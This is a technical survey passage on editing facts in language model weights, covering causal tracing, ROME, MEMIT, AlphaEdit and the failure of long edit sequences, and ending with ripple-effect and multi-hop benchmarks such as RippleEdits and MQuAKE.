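### Edits at random locations

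Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined the reverse question of whether a successful edit shows where a behavior is located. They tested this on Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, using the task of answering questions truthfully. Following earlier work on Inference-Time Intervention, they picked the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones, and added the mean difference between the two to each head's activations. This worked much better than the same procedure at 16 random heads, which often had no noticeable effect.

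The comparison is weaker evidence that the selected heads are special than it looks, because the same activations determined both which heads to choose and which vectors to add. A head that a probe can barely read will also yield a noisy vector, so the comparison may have reflected the quality of the vectors more than the role of the heads.

They therefore used gradient descent to find the best edit for each set of heads. Write $o$ for the combined output of a layer's heads, $W_h$ for the matrix that carries head $h$'s output into the residual stream, and $H$ for the chosen heads. The edit to the residual stream $r$ is

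$$r' = r + \langle a, o\rangle \sum_{h \in H} W_h b_h$$

Training adjusts the vectors $b_h$, which set the direction, and $a$, which sets the strength for each input. The loss falls as truthful answers become more probable relative to false ones, up to a threshold. With these optimised edits, random sets of 16 heads often performed as well as the selected ones, and both performed nearly as well as fine-tuning all the heads.

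Sixteen heads might offer too much freedom, so Wang and Veitch also tried 24 random heads one at a time. Five worked as well as the full fine-tuning, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. These edits are less local than they sound because, as the method is described, each edit writes to only one head, but its strength can still depend on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer.

The result concerns one behaviour in one model, and truthfulness may be more diffuse than a fact such as a tower's location. But it fits what happened with ROME. A crude edit works only in some places, while a strong optimiser finds an edit that works almost anywhere. Wang and Veitch conclude that, without further tests, a successful edit is little or no evidence of localisation. A useful claim about location should at least require the best available edit at the chosen place to work better than the best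 available edit at a random place.

### What studies in 2026 found

Researchers still use tracing to choose layers. *Moir* (2026) traces 100 CounterFact prompts per model and selects the consecutive MLP layers with the highest summed indirect effect for MEMIT to edit. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning, so a layer chosen for a base model may not suit its chat version. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traces general rules in GPT-J. The effect peaks in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and descriptions and in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances, so the paper's editor updates the two groups of layers separately.

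Direct comparisons with edits have given mixed results. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies two models that generate text by filling in masked tokens. In LLaDA, average traces and edit success were strongly correlated across layers ($\rho = 0.98$), but in Dream the correlation was only 0.33, because edits still worked in layers where the trace had faded. Two other methods of locating facts, gradient attribution and switching off MLP layers, agreed closely with tracing in both models, so they also matched edit success poorly in Dream.

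The most favourable evidence comes from *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026), which reports better and more specific edits at layers and words with stronger average traces. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found smaller differences in Gemma3. Its editor succeeded on 95.2% of edits at traced layers and 94.8% at the last three layers, with generality of 93.3% and 93.1% respectively. On a separate generalisation measure, traced layers scored 75.0 and the last three scored 70.9.

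Li, Chen and Wang (2024) make a much weaker claim in *Trace and Edit Relation Associations in GPT*. They traced the relation instead of the subject and chose layer 5 instead of 17. They reported that paraphrase success rose from 40.71% to 41.07%, a difference of two records out of 560.

These studies mostly compare averages over many facts, as Meng and colleagues did, while Hase and colleagues compared individual facts, so the results conflict less than they seem to. Averaging traces over many facts sometimes identifies a good range of layers to edit in a model, but there is little evidence that tracing a particular fact improves on that choice.

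### Choosing a layer in practice

The most direct way to choose a layer is to make the same edits at each candidate layer and compare the results. This sweep need not take more computation than tracing. With 652 facts in GPT-J on one GPU, Hase and colleagues needed about eight hours to run one editor at eight layers and about twelve hours to trace the facts. At that rate, editing 100 facts at each of the 28 layers would take a little over four hours. An average trace can narrow the range first, but the sweep should extend well beyond the trace's peak.

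*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) proposes a substitute that takes less compute and chooses layers from the gradients for both the old and the new answer. Gradient estimates can be unreliable on factual prompts, so it is sensible to check the method's choice with actual edits at a few layers.

The layer sweep should use the intended editor and the exact version of the model, since instruction tuning can change where tracing locates a fact and may also change the best layer to edit. The sweep should test every layer on the same facts, and the final test should use different ones. With 100 facts and a success rate near 95%, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, so a small difference between neighbouring layers is weak evidence that one is better.

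Results on paraphrases and neighbouring subjects are a better basis for choosing a layer than success on the original prompt, which ROME achieves at almost every layer. It also matters whether the edited model still describes the subject correctly. Hase and colleagues measured this by how much an edit raised the model's perplexity on its own earlier descriptions of the subject. Later layers generally did better on this measure, although earlier ones did better on most others. Including this measure moved the best overall layers slightly towards the middle.

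If the aim is to remove a fact, the lookup layers are better candidates for editing than the traced ones, and the sweep should also test edits with multiple-choice questions and retraining on related facts. For researchers who want to use tracing to understand the model, Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the subject with a similar one where possible, measuring differences between logits, and restoring single layers before trying windows. The examples in *KnowledgeDebugger* suggest repeating the trace with several wordings of the same fact.

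## Making many edits in one model

Most of the tests described so far applied each edit to a fresh copy of the model. A developer updating a model has to put thousands of edits into one copy, where they all change the same few weight matrices and can damage each other and the model's other knowledge. MEMIT, the extension of ROME by Meng and colleagues, handles 10,000 facts well if they are all available at the start. Facts that arrive over time are harder to add, and a long series of updates can leave the model unable to write a coherent sentence.

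### From one target vector to several layers

MEMIT edits a range of MLP layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. Meng and colleagues chose this range by causal tracing on 501 facts. Disabling the MLP layers greatly reduced the effect of restoring the residual stream in this range, but made little difference when the residual stream was restored above layer 8.

For each fact $i$, gradient descent finds a vector $\delta_i$ to add to the residual stream $h_i^L$ at the subject's last token, where $L$ is the last layer of the range:

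$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P} -\log p_{\,h_i^L+\delta}\,(o_i \mid x_j + p_i)$$

As in ROME, the $x_j$ are random prefixes, $p_i$ is the prompt, $o_i$ is the new object, and all weights stay fixed. The search takes at most 25 steps. *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) also lists a Kullback–Leibler penalty and weight decay in its settings for MEMIT, both of which the formula omits.

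The target activation is $z_i = h_i^L + \delta_i$. The layers share the work because smaller changes to each matrix should do less damage. MEMIT edits the lowest layer first, runs the model again, and then asks the next layer $l$ for an equal share of what is still missing:

$$r_i^{l} = \frac{z_i - h_i^{L}}{L-l+1}$$

Layer 3 has to supply a sixth of $\delta_i$, layer 4 a fifth of the remainder, and so on up to layer 8, which has to supply whatever remains. If $\delta_i$ has length 6 and layer 3 supplies only 0.4 instead of the required 1, then 5.6 remains and layer 4 has to supply 1.12.

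### One least-squares problem per layer

Within each layer, MEMIT looks for a matrix $\hat W$ that gives the right outputs for the new keys and changes the outputs for the old ones as little as possible:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \|\hat W K_0 - W K_0\|^2 + \|\hat W K_1 - V_1\|^2$$

The solution is $\hat W = W + \Delta$, with

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1, \qquad C_0 = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}[kk^{\top}]$$

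- $W$ is the layer's second MLP matrix before the edit.
- $K_0$ contains the keys of everything the layer already stores. Nobody has a complete list of these, so $C_0$ stands in for $K_0K_0^{\top}$.
- $K_1$ has one column for each new fact, the key of its subject averaged over random prefixes.
- $V_1$ contains the desired outputs, in the same order.
- $R$ is the difference between the desired and the current outputs. Its columns are the vectors $r_i^l$.
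- $C_0$ is an average over keys from ordinary text, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

For GPT-J, $\lambda$ is 15,000, so the old knowledge counts about as much as 15,000 typical keys. A larger $\lambda$ would protect that knowledge better but make the new facts harder to store.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of one objective. ROME insists that the new key return exactly the new value, while MEMIT only penalises the error. For a single fact, MEMIT's formula reduces to

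$$\Delta = \frac{r\,(C_0^{-1}k)^{\top}}{1 + k^{\top}C_0^{-1}k}$$

which differs from ROME's only by the 1 in the denominator. In the two-dimensional example used for ROME, the denominator rises from 1.5 to 2.5. The new key then returns $(2.2, 1)$ instead of the requested $(3, 1)$, but the output for the frequent key moves by only 0.4 instead of 0.67. MEMIT gives up some accuracy on the new fact to protect the old ones, and later layers in the range can make up part of the shortfall.

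### Ten thousand facts at once

Meng and colleagues inserted 10,000 CounterFact records into GPT-J and into GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion parameters. They ran the other editors only on GPT-J.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Overall | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 15.2 | 17.7 | 83.5 | 22.4 | 622.4 |
| | Fine-tuning | 99.4 | 77.0 | 46.9 | 67.6 | 293.9 |
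| | MEND | 15.7 | 18.5 | 83.0 | 23.1 | 618.4 |
| | ROME | 50.2 | 50.4 | 50.2 | 50.3 | 589.6 |
| | MEMIT | 98.9 | 88.6 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 619.9 |
| GPT-NeoX | None | 16.8 | 18.3 | 81.6 | 23.7 | 620.4 |
| | MEMIT | 97.2 | 82.2 | 70.8 | 82.0 | 606.4 |

MEND's neighbourhood score was high only because it left the model nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning inserted almost every fact but left the model unable to write normally, judging by its fluency score. MEMIT kept the text fluent, though its score on neighbouring facts in GPT-J fell by 9.8 points. On 10,000 true facts from zsRE, MEMIT's efficacy was 96.7, compared with 69.6 for fine-tuning and 21.0 for ROME.

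ROME is still a good choice for a handful of edits. It worked well up to 10 facts and generalised better than MEMIT at that scale, probably because it stores each value exactly. Its scores began to fall at 32 facts, while MEND's were already falling at 6.

The success of an edit also depends on the kind of fact. Every editor had trouble changing the sport an athlete plays, and for such relations MEMIT generalised better but did more damage to neighbouring facts. When Meng and colleagues mixed two relations in one batch of up to 700 facts, the score was close to the average of the two separate scores, so mixing relations had little effect of its own.

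The edits to GPT-J took 7.4 hours with MEMIT and 12.3 hours with ROME, compared with 29 minutes for fine-tuning and 98 seconds for MEND. MEMIT's implementation searched for the 10,000 target vectors one after another, although the searches are independent and could run in parallel.

### Batches and sequences

The comparison with ROME varies both the editing method and whether the edits were made together or in sequence. MEMIT solved for all 10,000 facts together, starting from the original weights. ROME can insert only one fact at a time, so each edit started from the weights left by the previous one. Even with the same editor, inserting the same facts as a batch or in sequence can produce very different models.

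Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, compared batch editing with one-by-one editing on LLaMA3-8B-Instruct. Batch editing still worked after 10,000 CounterFact edits. When they made the edits one by one, both MEMIT and AlphaEdit, an editor built for sequences, had failed by about 2,000 edits. Many papers use a sequence of smaller batches, such as 2,000 facts in 20 batches of 100. This is a much easier test than 2,000 single edits, so the number of edits is hard to interpret without the batch size.

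A small example shows why the order matters. Let the layer have two inputs and one output, and let its weights start at zero. Fact A has the key $(1, 0)$ and needs the output 1. Fact B has the key $(0.8, 0.6)$ and needs the output 0. The edit for A alone sets the weights to $(1, 0)$, which also raises the output for B to 0.8. If a second edit then corrects B by the smallest possible change, the weights become

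$$(1, 0) - 0.8\,(0.8, 0.6) = (0.36,\ -0.48)$$

B now returns 0, but the output for A has dropped from 1 to 0.36. Solving for both facts together gives the weights $(1, -1.33)$, which return 1 for A and 0 for B. Editing in sequence fails because the second calculation leaves out the first fact. MEMIT's $C_0$ represents the knowledge stored in the model before any edit and doesn't include the keys of earlier edits.

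### How the weights grow

Interference explains why a model forgets earlier edits, but long sequences of edits also destroy abilities that no edit was meant to change. Liu and colleagues attribute this to growth in the Frobenius norm of the edited matrices (the square root of the sum of squared entries). They distinguish editors that ignore earlier edits, editors that add the keys from earlier edits to the matrix they invert, and batch editing.

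Their argument is easiest to follow with a single weight. Suppose every key is 1, the old knowledge has a weight of 10, and every edit asks for the output to rise by 1. After $t$ edits the total change is

$$\text{earlier edits ignored: } \frac{t}{11}, \qquad \text{earlier keys included: } \sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{1}{10+i}, \qquad \text{batch: } \frac{t}{10+t}$$

After 1,000 edits, these come to 90.9, 4.6 and 0.99. An editor that leaves out the earlier keys makes the same size change each time. Including them makes each change smaller than the last, but the sum still grows logarithmically. In a batch, the sum never exceeds 1. Liu and colleagues proved upper bounds with the same three patterns for full matrices, assuming that keys and requested changes stay within fixed limits.

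These bounds are worst cases, since real edits don't all push in one direction, but the measured norms followed the same order over 10,000 edits. With the version of MEMIT that includes earlier keys, the norm shot up faster than any logarithm at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's accuracy on a sentiment test fell sharply. Liu and colleagues explain that near collapse the keys and requested changes grow along with the weights, so the assumption behind the bounds no longer holds. The timing is consistent with their explanation but doesn't show whether the growing norm causes the damage or is another symptom of it.

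The decline can also be gradual. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit 2,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J, one at a time, and the neighbourhood score fell steadily. MEMIT forgot just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME, and was less prone to the sudden collapse that a single ROME edit can cause.

### Two facts about one subject

Interference is worst when an editor changes two facts about the same subject, such as Apple's chief executive and headquarters. MEMIT computes the key from the subject's name and the random prefixes, so both facts have the same key. But it searches for each fact's value separately, and the two values differ.

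In the two-input example, the keys for A and B had a cosine similarity of 0.8, and a weight of $-1.33$ was enough to separate them. At a similarity of 0.99, the weight would have to be about $-7$, which would disturb many other outputs. If the keys are identical, no matrix can return both values, and least squares gives a compromise between them that may express neither fact.

The remedy is to search for one value that carries both facts. An editor called MEMIT-Merge groups the requests by subject and minimises the sum of their losses:

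$$v^* = \arg\min_{v} \sum_{j} -\log p_v\,(o_j^* \mid s, r_j)$$

In *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) tested this with questions and instructions that differed in form from the statements used for editing. Efficacy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was 22.4% without editing, 35.9% with MEMIT, 34.3% with AlphaEdit and 75.1% with MEMIT-Merge. MEMIT and AlphaEdit, which use separate values, therefore improved little on the unedited model.

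To find the cause of the remaining failures in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they then added random noise to the value and measured how large the noise could be before the model lost the new answer. A value used for one fact tolerated noise of length 92.9 on average, but a value used for several facts tolerated only 23.3. Rewording the prompt as a question or instruction shifted the edit's contribution to the layer's output by about 26.1, slightly more than a value used for several facts could tolerate. The comparison is rough, because a shift caused by rewording isn't random noise.

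Their editor, RoSE, replaces $C_0$ with the identity matrix, which reduced the shift to 17.4. It also searches for the value using several wordings of each fact. Efficacy in the Llama model rose to 87.3%, while the score for unrelated facts was almost the same as with MEMIT-Merge (64.8 and 65.2). They argue that $C_0$ is unnecessary because the keys of different subjects are nearly perpendicular, with an average similarity of 0.04 in their example. The measurements support this better than the proof does. In the proof, they assume that $K_1^{\top}C_0^{-1}$ times the difference between two wordings' keys is about zero, but the shift they are trying to explain is $R$ times that product, so it would be close to zero too. Small overlaps between keys could also add up over thousands of subjects.

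RoSE needs all the facts about a subject at once, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. If Apple's chief executive changes this year and its headquarters next year, the method cannot add the second fact without redoing the first.

### Writing only where old keys do not reach

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed to protect old knowledge by restricting the directions in which an update can act. They collect 100,000 keys from Wikipedia as $K_0$, compute the eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$, and keep those with eigenvalues close to zero, which are the directions that the old keys hardly use. With these eigenvectors as the columns of $\hat U$, the projection matrix is

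$$P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}, \qquad \text{so that}\quad \Delta P K_0 = 0 \ \text{ and }\ (W+\Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The layer's outputs for the old keys therefore stay the same however large the update is. For new facts with keys $K_1$, AlphaEdit computes the change

$$\Delta_{\text{AlphaEdit}} = RK_1^{\top}P\,\big(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I\big)^{-1}$$

The matrix $K_p$ contains the keys of all earlier edits, so the formula also penalises changes to those edits. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on the size of the update.

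Consider a layer with three inputs and one output, whose old keys all lie along the first axis. A new fact has the key $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and needs its output raised by 1. Ignoring the penalty on size, the smallest update without projection is $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, which also raises the output for the old key $(1,0,0)$ by 0.8. AlphaEdit can use only the second and third axes. Its update is $(0, 1.67, 0)$, which raises the new output by $0.6 \times 1.67 = 1$ and leaves the old one unchanged. This update is 1.67 times as long as the one without projection.

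An update of $(0, 0, 1.25)$ can still edit a second fact, with the key $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, without affecting the first. The two edits now use both free directions. Together they raise the output for a third key, $(0.6, 0.48, 0.64)$, by 1.6, and giving that output any other value means changing at least one of them. A fact whose key lies entirely along the first axis could never be edited. Protecting more old keys leaves fewer directions free, which tightens these limits.

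In a real model, there may be no completely free directions. GPT-2 XL's keys have 6,400 entries each, and 100,000 keys can easily span the whole space. This can leave the null space empty, as Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues (2026) point out in *LOKI*. Fang and colleagues therefore treat every direction with an eigenvalue of at most 0.01 as free. This makes the protection approximate, and it covers only what the sampled keys represent.

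The following scores are their results on CounterFact after 2,000 edits in batches of 100.

| Model | Editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | None | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | None | 16.2 | 18.6 | 83.1 |
| | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 22.2 | 24.3 | 78.5 |
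| | MEMIT | 94.7 | 85.8 | 60.5 |
| | AlphaEdit | 99.5 | 94.0 | 66.4 |

AlphaEdit was much better than MEMIT in LLaMA3, but in GPT-J its main advantage was protecting neighbouring facts. Even with AlphaEdit, LLaMA3's neighbourhood score fell by 21.6 points, so the mathematical guarantee did not cover many of the facts that the benchmark tests. LLaMA3 kept its scores on six general language tasks through 3,000 edits with AlphaEdit, while with the other editors they fell close to zero after 2,000.

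It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection, because AlphaEdit also takes earlier edits into account. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tested AlphaEdit with and without the keys from earlier edits, and the version without them deteriorated much sooner, as MEMIT did. The name MEMIT is ambiguous here too, because Fang and colleagues include the earlier keys in their formula for MEMIT in a sequence, while *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* classes MEMIT as an editor that ignores them.

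### Repeating AlphaEdit without a rival method

Nearly all comparisons of editors come from people proposing a new one, who have little incentive to find the best settings for the others. An exception is *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), who ran the published code and had no editor of their own to promote. Their results at 2,000 edits closely matched the original efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores, and they then continued to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact.

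| Model | Unedited | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT-2 XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

At 5,000 edits all four models scored close to 50, which is what a ruined model gets by chance. After 5,000 more edits, GPT-J recovered almost completely. Suresh and Hariharan could not say whether the recovery was real or came from the evaluation. More edits are unlikely to repair a model, and GPT-J's general abilities had not collapsed in between, so there may have been an error at 5,000 edits, which leaves the exact breaking point uncertain.

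The loss of general ability in Llama3-8B is clearer. Its F1 score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 after 10,000 edits. On BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short texts, it fell from above 0.8 to below 0.1. After about 5,000 edits, the model also became worse at distinguishing unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound dangerous.

Suresh and Hariharan could not reproduce AlphaEdit's fluency scores. The edited models wrote incoherent text even at 2,000 edits, when efficacy was above 99%. Part of the problem was a fault in the code that generates text, but replacing it fixed only the unedited models. The edits may have damaged the models' writing in a way that efficacy, which compares two probabilities, cannot detect.

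AlphaEdit transferred well to Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy of 99.8%, but reached only 45.3% in Gemma2-2B. Gemma normalises the MLP layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which rescales the change that the editor calculated. The result in Phi-3, where efficacy rose only from 46.4% to 48.9%, is weak evidence against AlphaEdit, because the unedited model already scored near chance, which suggests a problem in how the test was run.

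### Sequences and remedies in 2026

ROME and MEMIT can fail long before 1,000 edits. Eskandar and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct with one zsRE fact at a time. The table shows the average of efficacy, generalisation and specificity, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| ROME | 0.97 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
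| MEMIT | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| LOKI | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

AlphaEdit performed worse when the edits replaced hallucinated passages with longer correct texts. After 600 such edits, the perplexity of the desired text was about 9,000 in the Llama model but only 64 in Mistral-7B.

LOKI, Eskandar and colleagues' own editor, avoids the 56 hours they needed to collect AlphaEdit's statistics for this Llama model. It chooses layers separately for each fact and restricts updates to directions the weight matrix ignores. The theory behind this restriction is incomplete. Eskandar and colleagues argue that the matrix ignores every direction the old keys don't use, but protecting old outputs requires the converse, that the old keys don't use any direction the matrix ignores. Their measurements show only that the two sets of directions are more similar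 than expected by chance.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) tested editing methods on streams of 839 facts from CounterFact, 1,266 from KnowEdit and 1,301 from zsRE. ROME, MEMIT and MEND collapsed in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen3-8B, MEMIT still had an efficacy between 85% and 95% and ROME about 98%, but ROME preserved at most 20% of unrelated answers. How well a method withstands many edits thus depends heavily on the model, and a method with high efficacy can still do severe damage.

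ALOE gives each edit a gate, which should open only when the prompt concerns the edited fact. The gate responds to the whole request instead of just the subject's name, so two facts about one subject can have separate gates. In every test, at least 95.5% of edits succeeded and at least 98.1% of unrelated answers stayed the same, but the edits carried over to only 22% to 47% of rewordings. The gates rarely opened for rewordings, where their average activation was 0.06, compared with 0.86 for the original requests. ALOE also fits all its edits together, which may partly explain its advantage over editors that made their edits in sequence.

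The most direct remedy is to make the sequence give the same result as a batch. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* does this for MEMIT's objective with two running totals. If $r_i$ is the change that fact $i$ requires relative to the original weights $W_0$, then after $j$ edits (with all weights on old and new facts set to 1)

$$A_j = K_0K_0^{\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{j}k_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad B_j = \sum_{i=1}^{j} r_ik_i^{\top}, \qquad W_j = W_0 + B_jA_j^{-1}$$

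Each new fact adds one term to each total, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of edits. When Qwen3-8B was given 10,000 single edits with this method, the success rate on CounterFact was 98.8% after the first 1,000 and 91.3% after all 10,000. MMLU accuracy fell from 72.5% to 70.5%. The norm of the first edited layer still rose from 170 to 212. Only 11.3% of unrelated prompts kept their original output after 1,000 edits, and 8.8% after 10,000, so a model can avoid collapse and still answer many neighbouring questions differently.

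The equivalence is exact only if the keys and required changes stay fixed, as they do when only one layer is edited. But MEMIT edits several layers in turn, and each edit changes the keys of the next layer. Rounding errors can also accumulate. Facts about the same subject can still conflict, because the method would store two values under one key, just as a batch does. If a fact changes twice, its old value stays in the totals unless someone subtracts it.

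Other remedies leave the editor unchanged and trim each update afterwards, for example by setting its smallest entries to zero. When AlphaEdit was run on LLaMA3 without its earlier keys, four such methods delayed its collapse by only a few hundred edits.

### What to monitor during a sequence

The average success rate over all edits can stay high even as the model loses the oldest ones, so it is better to test a fixed sample of early edits repeatedly, together with some recent ones. The sample should include subjects with several edited facts, and the test should require the new answer to be the most probable of all, not just more probable than the old one.

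General benchmarks are informative only if the unedited model does well on them. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL appeared stable on some of Suresh and Hariharan's tests partly because their scores were already low before editing. MMLU and BoolQ showed the decline of Llama3-8B clearly. A model intended for public use should also be tested for which requests it refuses, and someone should read samples of its text, since the usual scores did not reflect the incoherent writing.

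Tracking the norm of each edited matrix takes almost no computation, so developers can record it after every edit and stop to run the slower tests when it rises unusually fast. No one has established a safe limit, and the norm can oscillate from one edit to the next. A steady norm also doesn't show that the model's answers are still correct.

Developers should also keep the original weights and a list of all edits. If the tests show damage, they can restore the original weights and insert the current facts in one batch, combining facts about the same subject. For 10,000 facts in GPT-J, this would take MEMIT a working day, which is often acceptable when the facts change slowly.

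## How far an edited fact reaches

An edit is of little use if the model applies it to only one question, even if it survives thousands of later edits. Suppose someone edits a model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The table lists prompts increasingly distant from that edit.

| Distance | Prompt | Response if the edit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "The Space Needle stands in the city of" | Paris |
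| Reversed question | "Which towers stand in Paris?" | A list that includes the Space Needle |
| Consequence | "The Space Needle is in the country of" | France |
| Two-step question | "Which river flows through the Space Needle's city?" | The Seine |
| Longer text | "Plan a day out that includes the Space Needle." | An itinerary in Paris |
| Challenge | "Are you sure? Every atlas puts it in Seattle." | The model keeps to Paris |

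### Paraphrases and reversed questions

ROME's paraphrase score of 96.4 in GPT-2 XL measures only how often the new object is more probable than the old one. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) had edited models write answers and another language model judge them. In three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters edited with ROME, only 42% to 49% of the answers to CounterFact paraphrases were judged correct. They used the repaired version of ROME, so the mismatched keys cannot explain the low scores.

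Reversed questions are harder to score. If an edit moves the Space Needle to Paris, the Eiffel Tower is still a correct answer to "Which tower stands in Paris?", so a model that leaves out the Space Needle hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Relations that hold in both directions avoid this problem. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new brother, Prince must also be that man's brother. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, included such relations in their RippleEdits benchmark but scored them together with other logical rules, so they report no separate figure for reversal.

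### Consequences in RippleEdits

RippleEdits has 2,000 facts that had recently entered Wikidata, 1,000 false facts about randomly chosen subjects and 1,000 false facts about popular ones. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 5,000.) Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average, divided among six tests:

- **Logical generalisation** applies rules such as the symmetry of siblings. Location is transitive, so a Space Needle in Paris is also in France.
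- **Compositionality I** combines the edited fact with a fact about the new object, such as the river that flows through Paris.
- **Compositionality II** reaches the edited subject through another one, as in "the city of the landmark from the 1962 World's Fair".
- **Subject aliasing** uses another name for the subject, such as Prince Roger Nelson for Prince.
- **Preservation** concerns relations with several objects. When Prince gains a brother, Tyka Nelson must remain his sister.
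- **Relation specificity** covers facts about the subject that should stay the same, such as the Space Needle's height.

Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked on the original question and only test questions the model could handle before the edit. An answer was correct if the right name appeared within 20 tokens. The table shows accuracy in GPT-2 XL, averaged over the three groups of facts.

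| Test | ROME | MEMIT | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | 26.5 | 29.0 | 39.1 |
| Compositionality I | 37.9 | 35.3 | 17.0 |
| Compositionality II | 37.7 | 39.1 | 13.6 |
| Relation specificity | 37.6 | 39.1 | 34.4 |

The last row may be the most worrying, because more than 60% of the answers were wrong after the edit, and they concern facts that the edit should not have changed. CounterFact's neighbourhood prompts cannot detect this damage.

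Averages over all six tests ranged from 38 to 66 across models, but two easy tests, subject aliasing and preservation, raise them. MEMIT in GPT-2 XL averaged 49.6 on popular subjects, with 100 on both of these tests and an average of only 24.4 on the other four. Popular subjects were harder in some respects. On logical generalisation in GPT-J, ROME scored 53.8 for random subjects and 5.5 for popular ones, perhaps because more facts depend on a well-known subject.

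Cohen and colleagues then tried stating the new fact in the prompt, introduced by "Imagine that". This beat ROME by 29 points in LLaMA and by more than 10 in GPT-NeoX. Among 200 of ROME's failures in LLaMA, the model gave the old answer in 20.5%, declined to answer in 45% and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5%. When the prompt method failed, the model declined to answer in 71% of cases and gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 18%.

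### Two-step questions in MQuAKE

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses questions built from chains of two to four facts, in which the object of each fact is the subject of the next. If an edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" must change too. MQuAKE-CF contains 9,218 chains with invented facts, and MQuAKE-T contains 1,868 chains with real changes between April 2021 and April 2023.

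Zhong and colleagues used 3,000 chains from MQuAKE-CF in their experiments. GPT-J could recall every fact in these chains before the edits. Each chain had three wordings of its question, and they counted the chain as correct if the model answered at least one of them correctly.

| Editor, on GPT-J | Edited facts recalled | Chains with every fact recalled | Multi-step questions answered | The same, with written reasoning |
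|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100.0 | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 46.9 | 26.5 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| MEND | 73.2 | 60.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 |
| ROME | 88.3 | 84.6 | 7.4 | 19.9 |
| MEMIT | 96.2 | 91.3 | 7.0 | 11.8 |

The third column shows that most of the failures did not come from an inability to recall the individual facts. After ROME's edits, GPT-J could recall every fact in 84.6% of the chains, yet it answered only 7.4% of the questions. GPT-J was not good at such questions before editing either, so its original score of 40.5% is a fairer standard than 100%. Asking the edited model to write out its reasoning raised its score to about half that standard. Zhong and colleagues corrected the 3,000-chain subset in September 2024 because some of its edits conflicted, so scores from before and after that date may not be comparable.

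The position of the edited fact in the chain should also matter. In "Which river flows through the Space Needle's city?", the edited fact comes first, and the prompt contains the subject's name, which triggers ROME's edit. In "In which city is the landmark of the 1962 World's Fair?", the edited fact comes second, and the name is missing unless the model writes it. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) separates the two cases in GPT-J, with 240 questions of the first kind and 359 of the second. It tests the edited step, the unedited step and the full question separately. But in RippleEdits, ROME scored about the same on both kinds in GPT-2 XL (37.9 and 37.7), so the missing name cannot be the whole problem.

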